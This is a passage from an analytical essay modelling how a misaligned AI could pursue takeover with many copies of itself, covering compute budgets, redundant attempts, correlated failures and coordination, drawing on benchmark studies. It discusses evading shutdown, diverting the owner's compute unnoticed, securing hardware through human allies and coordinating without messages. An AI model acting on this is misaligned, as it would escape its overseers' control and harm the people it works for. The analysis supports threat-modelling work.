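An illustrative budget shows how the prices combine. Suppose that one route takes 50 instances working for 1,000 hours, about six weeks without a break, and that an instance-hour costs $10. Then

50 × 1,000 × $10 = $500,000 a route,

and 20 routes cost $10 million. They require 1,000 instances if they all run at once. At the $22 an hour reported for Anthropic's automated researchers, the total would be $22 million.

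The hourly price could be even higher. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the hardware in their main estimate served paying customers at current prices, annual revenue would be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. Combined with Epoch's range for the number of agents, this implies $9 to $92 per agent-hour. Customers' prices include the developer's profit, so the owner of the chips would pay less. If an hour of a human engineer's work were worth one instance-hour, the same 20 routes would cost $50 million to $100 million with engineers paid $50 to $100 an hour.

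Whether $10 million is a lot depends on who is paying. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch. At that rate, it spends $10 million in a little over two hours. A group with $1 million can fund two routes, and adding a third means taking compute away from the first two.

The opportunity cost of trying another route to takeover is what the same compute would have achieved in its best other use. When chips would otherwise be idle, this is close to zero, and the marginal cost of another instance is little more than its electricity. When every chip is busy, a new instance displaces other work, so its marginal cost is not low even if the electricity is cheap.

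A group with a fixed budget has to choose between a few well-funded routes and many poorly funded ones. Suppose that $1 million pays for two routes, each with a 30% chance of success. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51%. The same money could instead fund 20 routes at a tenth of the budget each. The result then depends on how much a route suffers from having less money:

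| Chance of success for each of 20 smaller routes | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 3% | 46% |
| 10% | 88% |

If a route given a tenth of the money has a tenth of the chance of success (3%), spreading the money out is slightly worse than fully funding two routes. Spreading it out is much worse if a route needs a minimum amount of work before it has any real chance, and much better if the first few thousand instance-hours provide most of that chance.

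*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from Redwood Research, says that a model's performance at first rises roughly in line with the compute it uses and then levels off, so that each further gain requires more and more. This suggests that extra compute may be better used on the routes already under way until performance levels off, and then on a new route, provided that the new route does not fail for the same reasons as the others. The post also says that more capable models can handle longer tasks before their performance levels off, which would make it worthwhile to put more compute into each route.

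It is hard to predict how much computing capacity will be spare. Epoch's overview of AI chips says that demand still exceeds supply, which suggests that few chips are idle for long. Li and Bye think supply may grow faster than demand and leave a glut of agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes future demand as hard to estimate because it depends on how capable the models become and how widely people adopt them. An AI could find plenty of cheap capacity in a glut, but in a shortage it would compete with paying customers for every instance.

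### When someone else owns the chips

An AI that runs on its developer's hardware has no budget and no right to the chips, so the earlier assumption that it can spend money freely doesn't apply. It doesn't pay for the instances it uses, but they have other work to do. An instance that spends an hour on a takeover plan falls an hour behind on the task its owner assigned, unless it can do both in that time. The AI is therefore limited by how much work can go missing before someone notices.

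The owner can also end the runs, perhaps for a reason unrelated to suspicion, such as replacing the model with a newer one. If there is a 2% chance of this each day, a route that takes 1,000 hours has about a 43% chance of running to its end without being stopped. If all 20 routes depend on the same owner, they stop together, so the chance that any of them finishes can't exceed about 43%, however many the AI starts. Routes on several owners' hardware would not all stop at once, but the AI would need access to each owner's hardware.

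Karnofsky accepted that humans could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the servers. But he speculated that a large population of AIs would probably find some way to become safe from shutdown, and that a fairly modest amount of secure property could then house a huge number of them. If he is right, the budget must also include the first secure site, which may cost much more than running the copies. His examples of how AIs might get such a site include human allies who rent property and servers for them. With each ally, the AIs would again face the cost of recruitment and the risk of betrayal.

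### Steps that more compute does not shorten

More instances can speed up work that divides into separate parts. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries by letting agents search in parallel. Its lead agent still had to wait for each group of subagents to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. Anthropic also found that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could run in parallel than research did. Phil Trammell of Epoch argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

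More copies do not speed up some steps, such as a chemical reaction, a delivery, a building project or a court's decision. If a route takes 100 days and 60 of those are spent waiting for such steps, unlimited compute could shorten it to 60 days at best. Copies that think 50 times faster than people would cut the other 40 days to less than one, but the route would still take about two months.

An AI instance uses little computing power while it waits for a delivery, because it produces no tokens, although its context takes up memory unless the system stores it elsewhere. A human team draws wages while it waits. An AI could therefore start 20 slow steps at once and leave them to run, whereas a human group might be able to pay for only one or two. This makes slow steps one of the better cases for running redundant attempts, but only if each step itself costs little.

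Physical steps usually can't be copied the way an AI instance can, because each route may need its own equipment, premises and people. Suppose each of the 20 routes in the sample budget also needed ten people for 1,000 hours each, at $50 an hour. Wages would add $500,000 per route, as much as the compute, and bring the total to $20 million. If running the AI became free, the wages would still come to $10 million, and any of the 200 people could reveal the plan.

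## How much extra attempts help when copies fail together

If an AI can make twenty attempts at a step, how much the extra attempts help depends on whether they fail for separate reasons or for the same one. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Now suppose instead there is an 80% chance that the route is closed to every copy, perhaps because it requires an ability the model lacks. If the route is open, each attempt succeeds 25% of the time. The average success rate is still 5% (0.2 × 0.25), so someone who saw one attempt at each of many such routes could not tell the two cases apart. But twenty attempts have about a 20% chance of producing a success, and making two hundred would barely increase it.

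### Why failures fall slowly when difficulty varies

Let p again be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the AI knows p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. If p could have several values, the chance is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over those values. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this average is higher than the formula gives for the average p, unless p does not vary.

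For example, suppose that p is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, so that its average is 50%. If every attempt really had a 50% chance, twenty attempts would all fail about once in a million times. Averaging over the possible values gives

average of (1 − p)ᵏ = 1 ÷ (k + 1),

so twenty attempts all fail about 5% of the time. It would take about a million attempts to bring that down to one in a million. When p is fixed, failures fall exponentially, which means that each extra attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Here they fall as a power of k, and halving the remaining risk requires about twice as many attempts each time.

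In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out when this slower decline occurs. It depends on how common problems with a very low single-attempt success probability, p, are. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), for some positive constant b, then the average failure rate after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b) when k is large. Under mild assumptions, the reverse is also true.

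This is roughly because, after k attempts, a model has usually solved the problems whose p is well above 1/k and failed on those whose p is well below it. The share still unsolved is therefore proportional to the share with p below 1/k, which is itself proportional to (1/k)ᵇ. In the example with equally likely values, b = 1. When b is smaller, more problems have p near zero, and the unsolved share falls more slowly with extra attempts.

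Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 mathematics problems. Failures fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law when averaged across problems. They also examined repeated attempts to make AI models answer harmful requests. One model, Llama 3 8B, eventually answered every request, so there were no nearly hopeless cases, and failures fell faster than any power law.

In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) estimated b at 0.34 for a small Llama model on 164 programming problems. At that value, halving the share of unsolved problems takes nearly eight times as many attempts. They also showed that when b is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, because a few problems take so long. The rule that a success costs c ÷ p on average therefore applies only when p is known. If an AI kept trying a route of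 unknown difficulty until it worked, its average cost might be infinite.

An AI seeking power would rarely know its chance of success at a particular step. Uncertainty about that chance affects the calculation in the same way as variation in the chance of success across many test problems. Easily obtained evidence about whether an approach can work at all could help the AI more than a large number of attempts.

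Attempts could also fail together because they depend on one another. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) offers one model in which problems vary in difficulty and another in which attempts are correlated. In the second, k attempts are worth 1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/k^κ independent ones, where κ measures the dependence. If κ were 1, twenty attempts would be worth about 3.6 independent ones. Both models fit the data well, so we cannot tell from the success curves alone which explanation is right.

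Bay and Yearick provide more direct evidence from records of a small Llama model making 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems, in five separate sessions. A problem's success rate barely changed from one session to the next. This suggests that copies working separately on a problem fail together mainly because the problem is hard for all of them. If copies exchange messages or face an opponent who reacts, their failures could be much more dependent on one another.

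### Repeated attempts on real tasks

Much of this theory was developed to explain the results of Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Monkeys*. They ran models up to 10,000 times on each problem and measured coverage, also called pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Four of their five tests covered mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming. The fifth, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real issues from open-source software projects, and each attempt was a complete run by an agent that could read and edit the code. Every attempt at a problem used the same instructions, without access to the other attempts, so attempts varied only because of the randomness in how a model picks its next token.

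On SWE-bench Lite, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o and cost less than a third as much. But those five attempts solved 30% of the issues, whereas they would have solved 58% if all the issues had been equally hard.

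Later tests of much stronger models show a similar shortfall. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code the agent had written so far. Ten models each made eight attempts at every chain. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of visual software engineering, gave agents three attempts at each task. The fourth column below shows what the one-attempt success rate would imply if every problem were equally hard.

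| Model and test | Attempts | Solved with one attempt | Expected if all were equally hard | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 250 | 15.9% | over 99.9% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 10,000 | 0.02% | about 86% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, chains of requests | 8 | 66.7% | over 99.9% | 83.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, chains of requests | 8 | 51.1% | 99.7% | 77.5% |
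| GPT-6 Astra, chains of requests | 8 | 53.2% | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, game tasks in CUA-SWE | 3 | 37.9% | 76% | 62.1% |

Extra attempts helped in every row, but the results never came near the figure for equally hard problems. Models failed some problems on every attempt. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia, a family of small models, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts each. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), three attempts by the model Qwen3.8-Max raised the share of tasks solved only from 22.8% to 27.9%, and it solved nothing in 20 of the 46 task families.

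The table also shows that models with similar success rates can gain different amounts from repetition. GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash each completed about half the chains with one attempt, but seven more attempts added 26 percentage points for GLM and only 11 for Astra. Astra tends to succeed or fail on the same chains each time. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, Astra's results on yes-or-no tasks hardly changed over ten attempts, while two other models came close to its score after several attempts.

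*Bank-World* (2026) found a similar contrast in eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Claude Opus succeeded every time on six tasks and never on eight. Gemini did not succeed every time on any task, but it failed every time on only six, so it completed 19 tasks at least once, compared with 17 for Opus. An employer would probably prefer the more consistent model, but extra attempts help more when results vary. If models become more consistent as they improve, their first attempts will be better and extra attempts will help less, though Astra's large gain on the game tasks suggests that this depends on the kind of work.

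### Checking results and paying for failures

In the programming tests of Brown and colleagues, automatic checks identified the attempts that had worked, and a failed attempt had no consequence beyond the compute it used. Without such checks, most of the benefit disappears. On competition mathematics, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama 3 8B from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the researchers had to pick one answer without knowing the correct one, by majority vote or with a model that scored the answers, the best improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

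Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because, with enough attempts, it returns the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, further attempts only make it more likely to win, even when some attempts are right. In the records of 500 mathematics problems, at least one of 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%.

The earlier five-step plan had an 85% chance of success because the copies could tell which of the five attempts at each step had worked. If they could not tell, and had to build on one attempt chosen at random, each step would succeed only 50% of the time, and the plan's chance of success would fall back to 3% despite the 25 attempts.

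Asking other copies to judge the results may not solve this. Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models review finished code, half of it correct, and the verdicts were right 53% of the time on average. Suppose 5% of attempts at a step succeed, and a reviewer accepts 92% of the good results and 77% of the bad ones, which is close to the best any model in that study did at telling them apart. Only about 6% of the accepted results would be good. Unnoticed mistakes also damage later steps. Requests that built on broken code failed about twice as often as those that built on working code.

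The second condition was that failures use up only compute. On the route with a 5% chance of success per attempt, each failure might also have a one-in-five chance of closing the route for good, for instance because someone strengthens a defence. The chance of success within twenty successive attempts would then fall from 64% to 21%, and unlimited attempts would barely raise it.

Some parts of a takeover plan would meet both conditions. An AI could write a program or solve an engineering calculation in private, test the result and discard the failures. Raising money meets only the first condition, since the account balance shows whether an attempt worked, but a failed investment uses up funds. Predicting how a government will respond meets only the second. The AI can produce a hundred predictions with little compute, but it will not know which is right until the government responds.

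Extra attempts help less when a failure harms later attempts or when success is hard to verify. Trying to win over an official may have both problems, because an official who refuses will remember being asked, and one who agrees may be lying. An open bid for control would show fairly quickly whether it had succeeded, but a failure could end the whole undertaking, which is why the copies in Karnofsky's scenario wait and prepare. Extra attempts therefore help most with private preparation and least with steps that depend on how other people react. An AI could rehearse those steps in a simulation, but if the same model wrote the simulation, it might leave out whatever the model had failed to consider.

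### Common causes and shared mistakes

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components meant to back each other up. If all of a building's emergency generators are in its basement, one flood can stop them all, and adding another generator there would not protect against the flood.

A common cause of failure can greatly reduce the five-step plan's chance of success, even if the average chance per attempt stays at 50%. This average holds if each step independently has a 20% chance of being closed to every copy, and attempts at an open step succeed 62.5% of the time. With five attempts per step, the plan then has a 32% chance of success, compared with 85% when all attempts are independent. More attempts cannot raise it above 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is the chance that all five steps are open.

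The result is different if one cause affects all the steps together, so that there is a 20% chance that every step is closed and an 80% chance that every step is open. Five attempts per step then give the plan a 77% chance of success. Dependence between attempts at the same step lowers a plan's chance of success, but dependence between steps can raise it, because the closed steps tend to occur together. A weakness that runs through everything a model does may therefore harm the plan less than five unrelated weaknesses, one at each step.

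Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having separate teams write the same program. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently from one specification. They ran the programs on a million inputs and found that several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Separate people can therefore share failures too, so human conspirators would not get full independence just by recruiting different people.

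There is also evidence that AI models from different companies make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

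If two attempts at a step both fail, it makes little difference to redundancy whether they fail in the same way, unless the AI has to choose between results by vote. In that case, attempts that share a mistake can outvote the correct ones.

A hiring simulation in the same study is closer to the case of repeated attempts. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings of 20 firms were unrelated, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Applying to 20 firms therefore helped far less than 20 independent chances would have. Some of the gap is not due to error, since any competent recruiter would turn down an unsuitable applicant.

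In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, but that range comes from earlier research in which people did not forecast the same events, so the comparison is loose. The measure also overstates shared mistakes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors simply because they faced the same outcomes.

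These models are now old, but the other evidence suggests that newer ones differ less from one another, not more. Kim and colleagues found more agreement among better models. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests of ten 2026 models, on the first attempt, all ten failed at 16% of the chains and all ten succeeded at another 16%. If the models' failures had been unrelated, fewer than one chain would have fallen into these groups.

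Extra attempts can help a lot even when their outcomes are correlated. In the mathematics data of Brown and colleagues, 10,000 attempts by Llama 3 8B raised the share of solved problems from 27% to 98%, although the correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.48. A formula from survey statistics limits the value of any number of measurements with correlation ρ to that of 1/ρ independent ones, which would make the 10,000 attempts worth about two. But the formula concerns how precisely one can estimate an average, as Bay and Yearick point out, and redundancy needs only one success.

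Copies of one model have even more in common than models from different companies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave the same name to their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents each to create something impressive. Over half built either ray tracers, which draw images by calculating the paths of light, or self-hosting compilers, which can translate their own source code into a form a computer can run. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

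The agents also acted alike when this hurt them. They played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does badly if all of them do it. All the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different contexts and are not all the same model, but still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. These are selected examples and Anthropic reports no human comparison group, so they do not show how much more alike the agents were than people would be.

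If 25 copies each chose a route to takeover, and their choices were as uniform as the agents' branch names, about 15 would choose the same route. One instance could prevent this by assigning each copy a different route, but it would first have to think of 25 good routes, and all of them would reflect what a single model finds plausible.

### Varying the attempts

An AI could try to make its copies less alike by giving them different instructions, tools or information, or by adding other models. The evidence on instructions is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others in which changing the prompts and randomness settings did not make a model's code more varied. Bay and Yearick cite work in which more varied prompts improved the results of choosing the best of several answers.

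Cuadron and Gupta ran four models with three other versions of the software that lets a model read files, edit code and run programs. The models completed no more chains than before, and often fewer, and they failed largely at the same requests.

Using different models helped more, but no more than repeating the best one. Together, the first attempts of ten models completed 84% of the chains, compared with 51% for one attempt by the average model. Eight attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 alone also completed 84%. According to Cuadron and Gupta, a stronger model succeeds at more of the same difficult requests. An AI that already had the strongest model would therefore gain little from adding weaker ones, which also might not share its goals.

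When the researchers told agents after each failed request only that verification had failed, and gave them one chance to repair the code, average completion rose from 51% to 59%. Repeating the message helped less and less. Two of the models repaired about 30% of their mistakes after one message and 54% to 59% after eight. Telling an agent once which tests had failed helped as much as about three rounds of being told only that verification had failed.

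An AI whose attempts fail against human opponents would often get no such explanation, and its opponents would have reason to hide the cause. It could still learn something from how each attempt went. The attempts in Brown and colleagues' experiments were isolated from one another, so an AI that passed lessons from one attempt to the next might do better than their curves suggest. But it might also pass on a wrong diagnosis, which would lead all the later copies to avoid a good route or repeat a bad one.

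### Many attempts at one route or attempts at many routes

A failed attempt is evidence that a route is closed. The route from the beginning of this section had a 20% chance of being open, and the first attempt on it had a 5% chance of success. After five failures, the chance that the route is open drops to about 6%. The sixth attempt then has only a 1.4% chance of success, compared with 5% for a first attempt on a comparable untried route.

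Meir and colleagues prove a general version of this. Given a large collection of problems of unknown difficulty and a fixed number of attempts, the best way to solve as many as possible is to try every unsolved problem once before retrying any of them. On SWE-bench Lite, this method solved as many problems as persisting with each one until it was solved, but with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. The proof also covers imperfect checks, as long as the rates of wrongly rejecting good answers and wrongly accepting bad ones add up to less than 100%.

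The same reasoning applies when only one route has to work. Suppose that an AI can make twenty attempts in all, and that each route, independently of the others, has a 20% chance of being open and a 25% chance of success per attempt if it is:

| Routes | Attempts at each | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 34% |
| 5 | 4 | 52% |
| 10 | 2 | 60% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |

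Spreading the attempts over twenty routes restores the 64% chance of success that independent attempts would give. Copying the model makes it easy to add attempts at a route the AI already has, but the gain comes from adding routes, and each new route needs its own plan and often its own equipment or helpers. An AI would also presumably start with its best routes, so the twentieth would be worse than the first.

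Different routes can also share a cause of failure. In the sample budget, 20 small routes with a 10% chance each gave an 88% chance that at least one would work. There might instead be a 50% chance that something blocks all 20, such as a skill the model lacks or a defence that protects every target, and a 20% chance of success for each route if nothing does. Each route's overall chance would still be 10%, but the chance that at least one works would fall to 49%.

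## Coordination among copies

In the last example, twenty attempts gave a 64% chance of success only because the copies spread out over twenty routes. The five-step plan also depended on copies passing on what they achieved. Even if the copies all want the same thing, they could still get in one another's way, repeat work or fail to share what they know.

### Why working together might cost copies little

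In a forum post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that companies gain from growing, for instance by spreading fixed costs over more output, but that the cost of coordinating staff rises faster than their number and eventually stops growth. Dai expects a company staffed by copies of one AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to avoid almost all of this cost if the copies share an aim, because they wouldn't have to check each other for shirking or guess what a colleague was hiding. On efficiency grounds, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

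The coordination problems that Dai lists arise because people want different things, so copies with a single goal could do without the incriminating records that terrorist leaders keep. But even colleagues who trust one another completely have to find out what the others are doing, because each knows different things. Copies with identical weights have the same problem, since each has its own context. They can easily synchronise databases, as Bostrom's copies do, but a copy of a language model can use an entry only after reading it, which takes tokens and fills up its context.

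Copies might need fewer messages than people do to coordinate if each can work out what the others will choose. The forum post *a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying* outlines an argument that good reasoners come to reason alike, because there is a best action to find for a given situation and goal, while biased thinkers differ in their biases. The post is about AIs with different goals. Copies of one model have the further advantage of starting with the same way of reasoning.

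In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents coordinated without messages. Three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, they soon agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, they still kept prices up by matching one another to the penny on a public listings board. The board helped them coordinate, so they weren't relying on prediction alone.

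Reasoning alike helps copies when they should all do the same thing, but not when they need to divide up routes. If twenty copies all conclude that the same route is best, their chance of success in the earlier example is only 20%. If each picks one of the twenty routes at random, some routes get several attempts and others none, but the chance is still about 60%, close to the 64% from a perfect division. Copies can therefore get most of the benefit without exchanging messages, as long as something makes their choices differ. They would get the rest if they shared a list of routes and each had a different number in its instructions.

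Eric Drexler argues against taking cooperation among AI systems for granted. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligent AI. He concludes that people can readily avoid collusion among systems that only answer questions, and could therefore use them to work on AI safety. A common reply is that if twenty systems far cleverer than people would all gain by cooperating, it is rash to assume they won't find a way. One participant in the debate thinks careful design could make collusion very unlikely in a large group of AIs, but that two very capable AIs set against each other would probably collude.

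Drexler's argument is weaker for copies that already share a goal, because it is hard to give a copy that cares only about that goal a reason to betray the others. The people in charge could still restrict what each copy knows and whom it can contact. The more the copies need to tell one another, the more these restrictions would disrupt their plans.

### Separate attempts and shared projects

Copies making separate attempts need to divide up the routes, avoid interfering with one another, and signal when one has succeeded so the rest can stop. Even separate attempts can interfere seriously with one another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Copies on separate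 routes could interfere in the same way through anything they share, such as computing power or a bank account.

The stop signal takes only one message, but it has to be true. Cuadron and Gupta found that models are poor judges of finished work, so a copy could easily announce a success that hadn't happened and end nineteen useful attempts. An opponent might also send a false signal. Anthropic tested how well agents cope with false reports by giving each one four sources of information, one of which sometimes gave false information. The sources overlapped enough for the agent to notice contradictions. As the false reports became more frequent, the model Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its choices correctly, but the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

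A divided project takes more coordination, because each copy's part has to fit the others and a change to one part can affect many of them. The number of possible pairs among n copies is n(n − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n. The table shows what this could mean, assuming for simplicity that every copy sends every other copy a 1,000-token report once an hour and that each pair of parts has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of not fitting together.

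| Copies | Possible pairs | Tokens read per hour | Chance that all the parts fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 90,000 | 96% |
| 25 | 300 | 600,000 | 74% |
| 80 | 3,160 | 6.3 million | 4% |

Going from 10 copies to 80 multiplies the total reading by 70. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, point out that the formula gives an upper limit, because it counts possible relationships, not the messages agents actually send. A sensible design keeps most parts separate. It may also send all reports through one coordinator, which would read 79,000 tokens an hour with 80 copies. But the coordinator can delay the other copies, and its mistakes become a shared cause of failure.

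### A search that divides easily

Anthropic compared a coordinating group of agents with independent agents at finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, a task that suits both. The group's 45 agents had the same instructions, and each had its own virtual machine. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, while a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

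Anthropic judged the group and the independent agents, both using the model Mythos Preview, comparable in tokens per flaw when counting only findings in the core directories, where the independent agents had to look. In total, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens (about 100,000 per flaw), and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million (about 310,000 per flaw). This threefold difference overstates the benefit of coordination because roughly half of the group's findings lay outside the core directories.

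The comparison also changed two things at once, because the agents in the group could both talk to one another and choose where to search. Given the same choice, independent agents might have found many of the easier flaws too. The group did build its own tools, and its members specialised in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this to give coordinated searches the advantage in future. The choice of model also mattered, since a coordinating group using Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

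The two methods together found 275 flaws, only 12 of which appeared in both sets of results. The group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, although it used four times as many tokens. An AI looking for weaknesses or opportunities might therefore do better to split its copies between the two methods than to choose one.

Missing a flaw in this task did not harm anyone else's search, so the task is a good model for many copies each looking for a workable route, but a poor one for copies carrying out a complicated route together.

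### Building something together

To test agents that depend on one another, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each group had a forum and a shared code repository. Some groups had to form their own teams, some were assigned roles, and some worked under an agent acting as chief executive. These arrangements made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

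The models differed in how they combined their work. Programmers submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which others can merge into the main version. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a steeply falling share of their requests as the groups grew. Eighty Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 requests and eighty Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on files that other agents had also written.

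A merged change isn't necessarily a good one, as the quality of the games shows. But copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview keep to separate files, which is what copies on separate routes need to do, so by this measure both models are already suited to parallel attempts. Keeping to separate files helps less when the parts have to fit together closely.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced 652 programming tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. The features are compatible, but building them means changing overlapping code. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. The paired agents could message each other at any time, which reduced direct clashes between their edits but did not make them more successful. The researchers found that agents sent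 vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partner was doing.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with the newer Opus 4.8 in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In 70 of their 155 cases, the two agents' changes had to connect through a shared interface. In the other 85, both agents had to change the same code. A single solution could satisfy both requests in those cases, but simply combining two separate solutions could not.

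| Kind of task | One agent given both requests | Two agents unaware of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Changes must connect | 86% | 57% |
| Changes clash | 62% | 16% |

Telling the agents about each other did not help significantly. A message channel recovered only a small part of the loss and used more tokens. The agents usually discussed the right subjects, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Mismatches between their changes can also be hard to see. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) tests for changes that merge without visible conflict but fail when the combined program runs, because each agent worked from outdated information about the other's code.

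These results suggest that a second copy is more useful as a backup than as a partner. On the tasks where changes must connect, an AI could have a second copy of Opus 4.8 repeat the whole job. If there were a way to tell which attempt had worked, the chance of success would range from 86% if the copies always failed together to 98% if their attempts were independent. On the tasks with clashing changes, the range would be 62% to 86%, compared with 16% for two copies working as partners. Using a backup takes more work in total, because each copy does the whole job, and it isn't possible when the job is too large for one copy.

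### Combining what each copy knows

Copies may also have to make a joint decision when each has only part of the relevant information. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent showed that the other was better.

Groups using Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could judge the evidence. The groups failed because agents didn't mention what only they knew, or didn't insist on it once the others seemed to agree. Human groups make the same mistake. The test was designed to elicit this mistake, so the agents would probably do better on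 decisions where the shared facts pointed to the right option.

This weakness would matter most for the single, well-prepared attempt that Karnofsky describes. One copy might find a fatal flaw in the plan but fail to persuade the others, who would then go ahead together. If the copies made separate attempts, the same failure might ruin only one attempt.

Four copies could avoid the problem by giving all their facts to one of them, since a single agent with all the facts did so well. This becomes harder as the amount of information grows. Anthropic notes that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it, and a single copy can hold only a limited amount of context.

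### When a larger team helps

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, testing 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets so that a team couldn't do better just by using more computation.

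Teams did best on financial analysis. With one agent in charge, they raised the average score from 35% to 63%, because different agents could look into news, company filings and business operations at the same time. They did worst on planning tasks in Minecraft, where a single agent scored 57% and the four kinds of team scored between 17% and 35%. A single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. In a team of three, one agent looked up the recipe and another checked materials that everyone could already see, so only the third did anything useful. Averaged over all the tasks, the teams did almost exactly as well as a single agent.

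Teams also needed more rounds of reasoning, averaging 26 when all the agents communicated, compared with about 7 for a single agent. The researchers fitted a curve in which the number of rounds grows with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than triples the rounds. Under a fixed budget, each agent can therefore do less reasoning. However, the largest teams they tested had only nine agents, so the curve is weak evidence about teams of hundreds.

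In one of the four arrangements, the agents worked without communicating and together succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 47% for a single agent. This arrangement differs from the parallel attempts in the redundancy argument because the agents split one budget and the system joined their answers without checking which was right. Producing several whole answers and picking the best is closer to redundancy, and *ToMAS* (2026) cites earlier research in which this often matched or beat a team of agents on the same budget.

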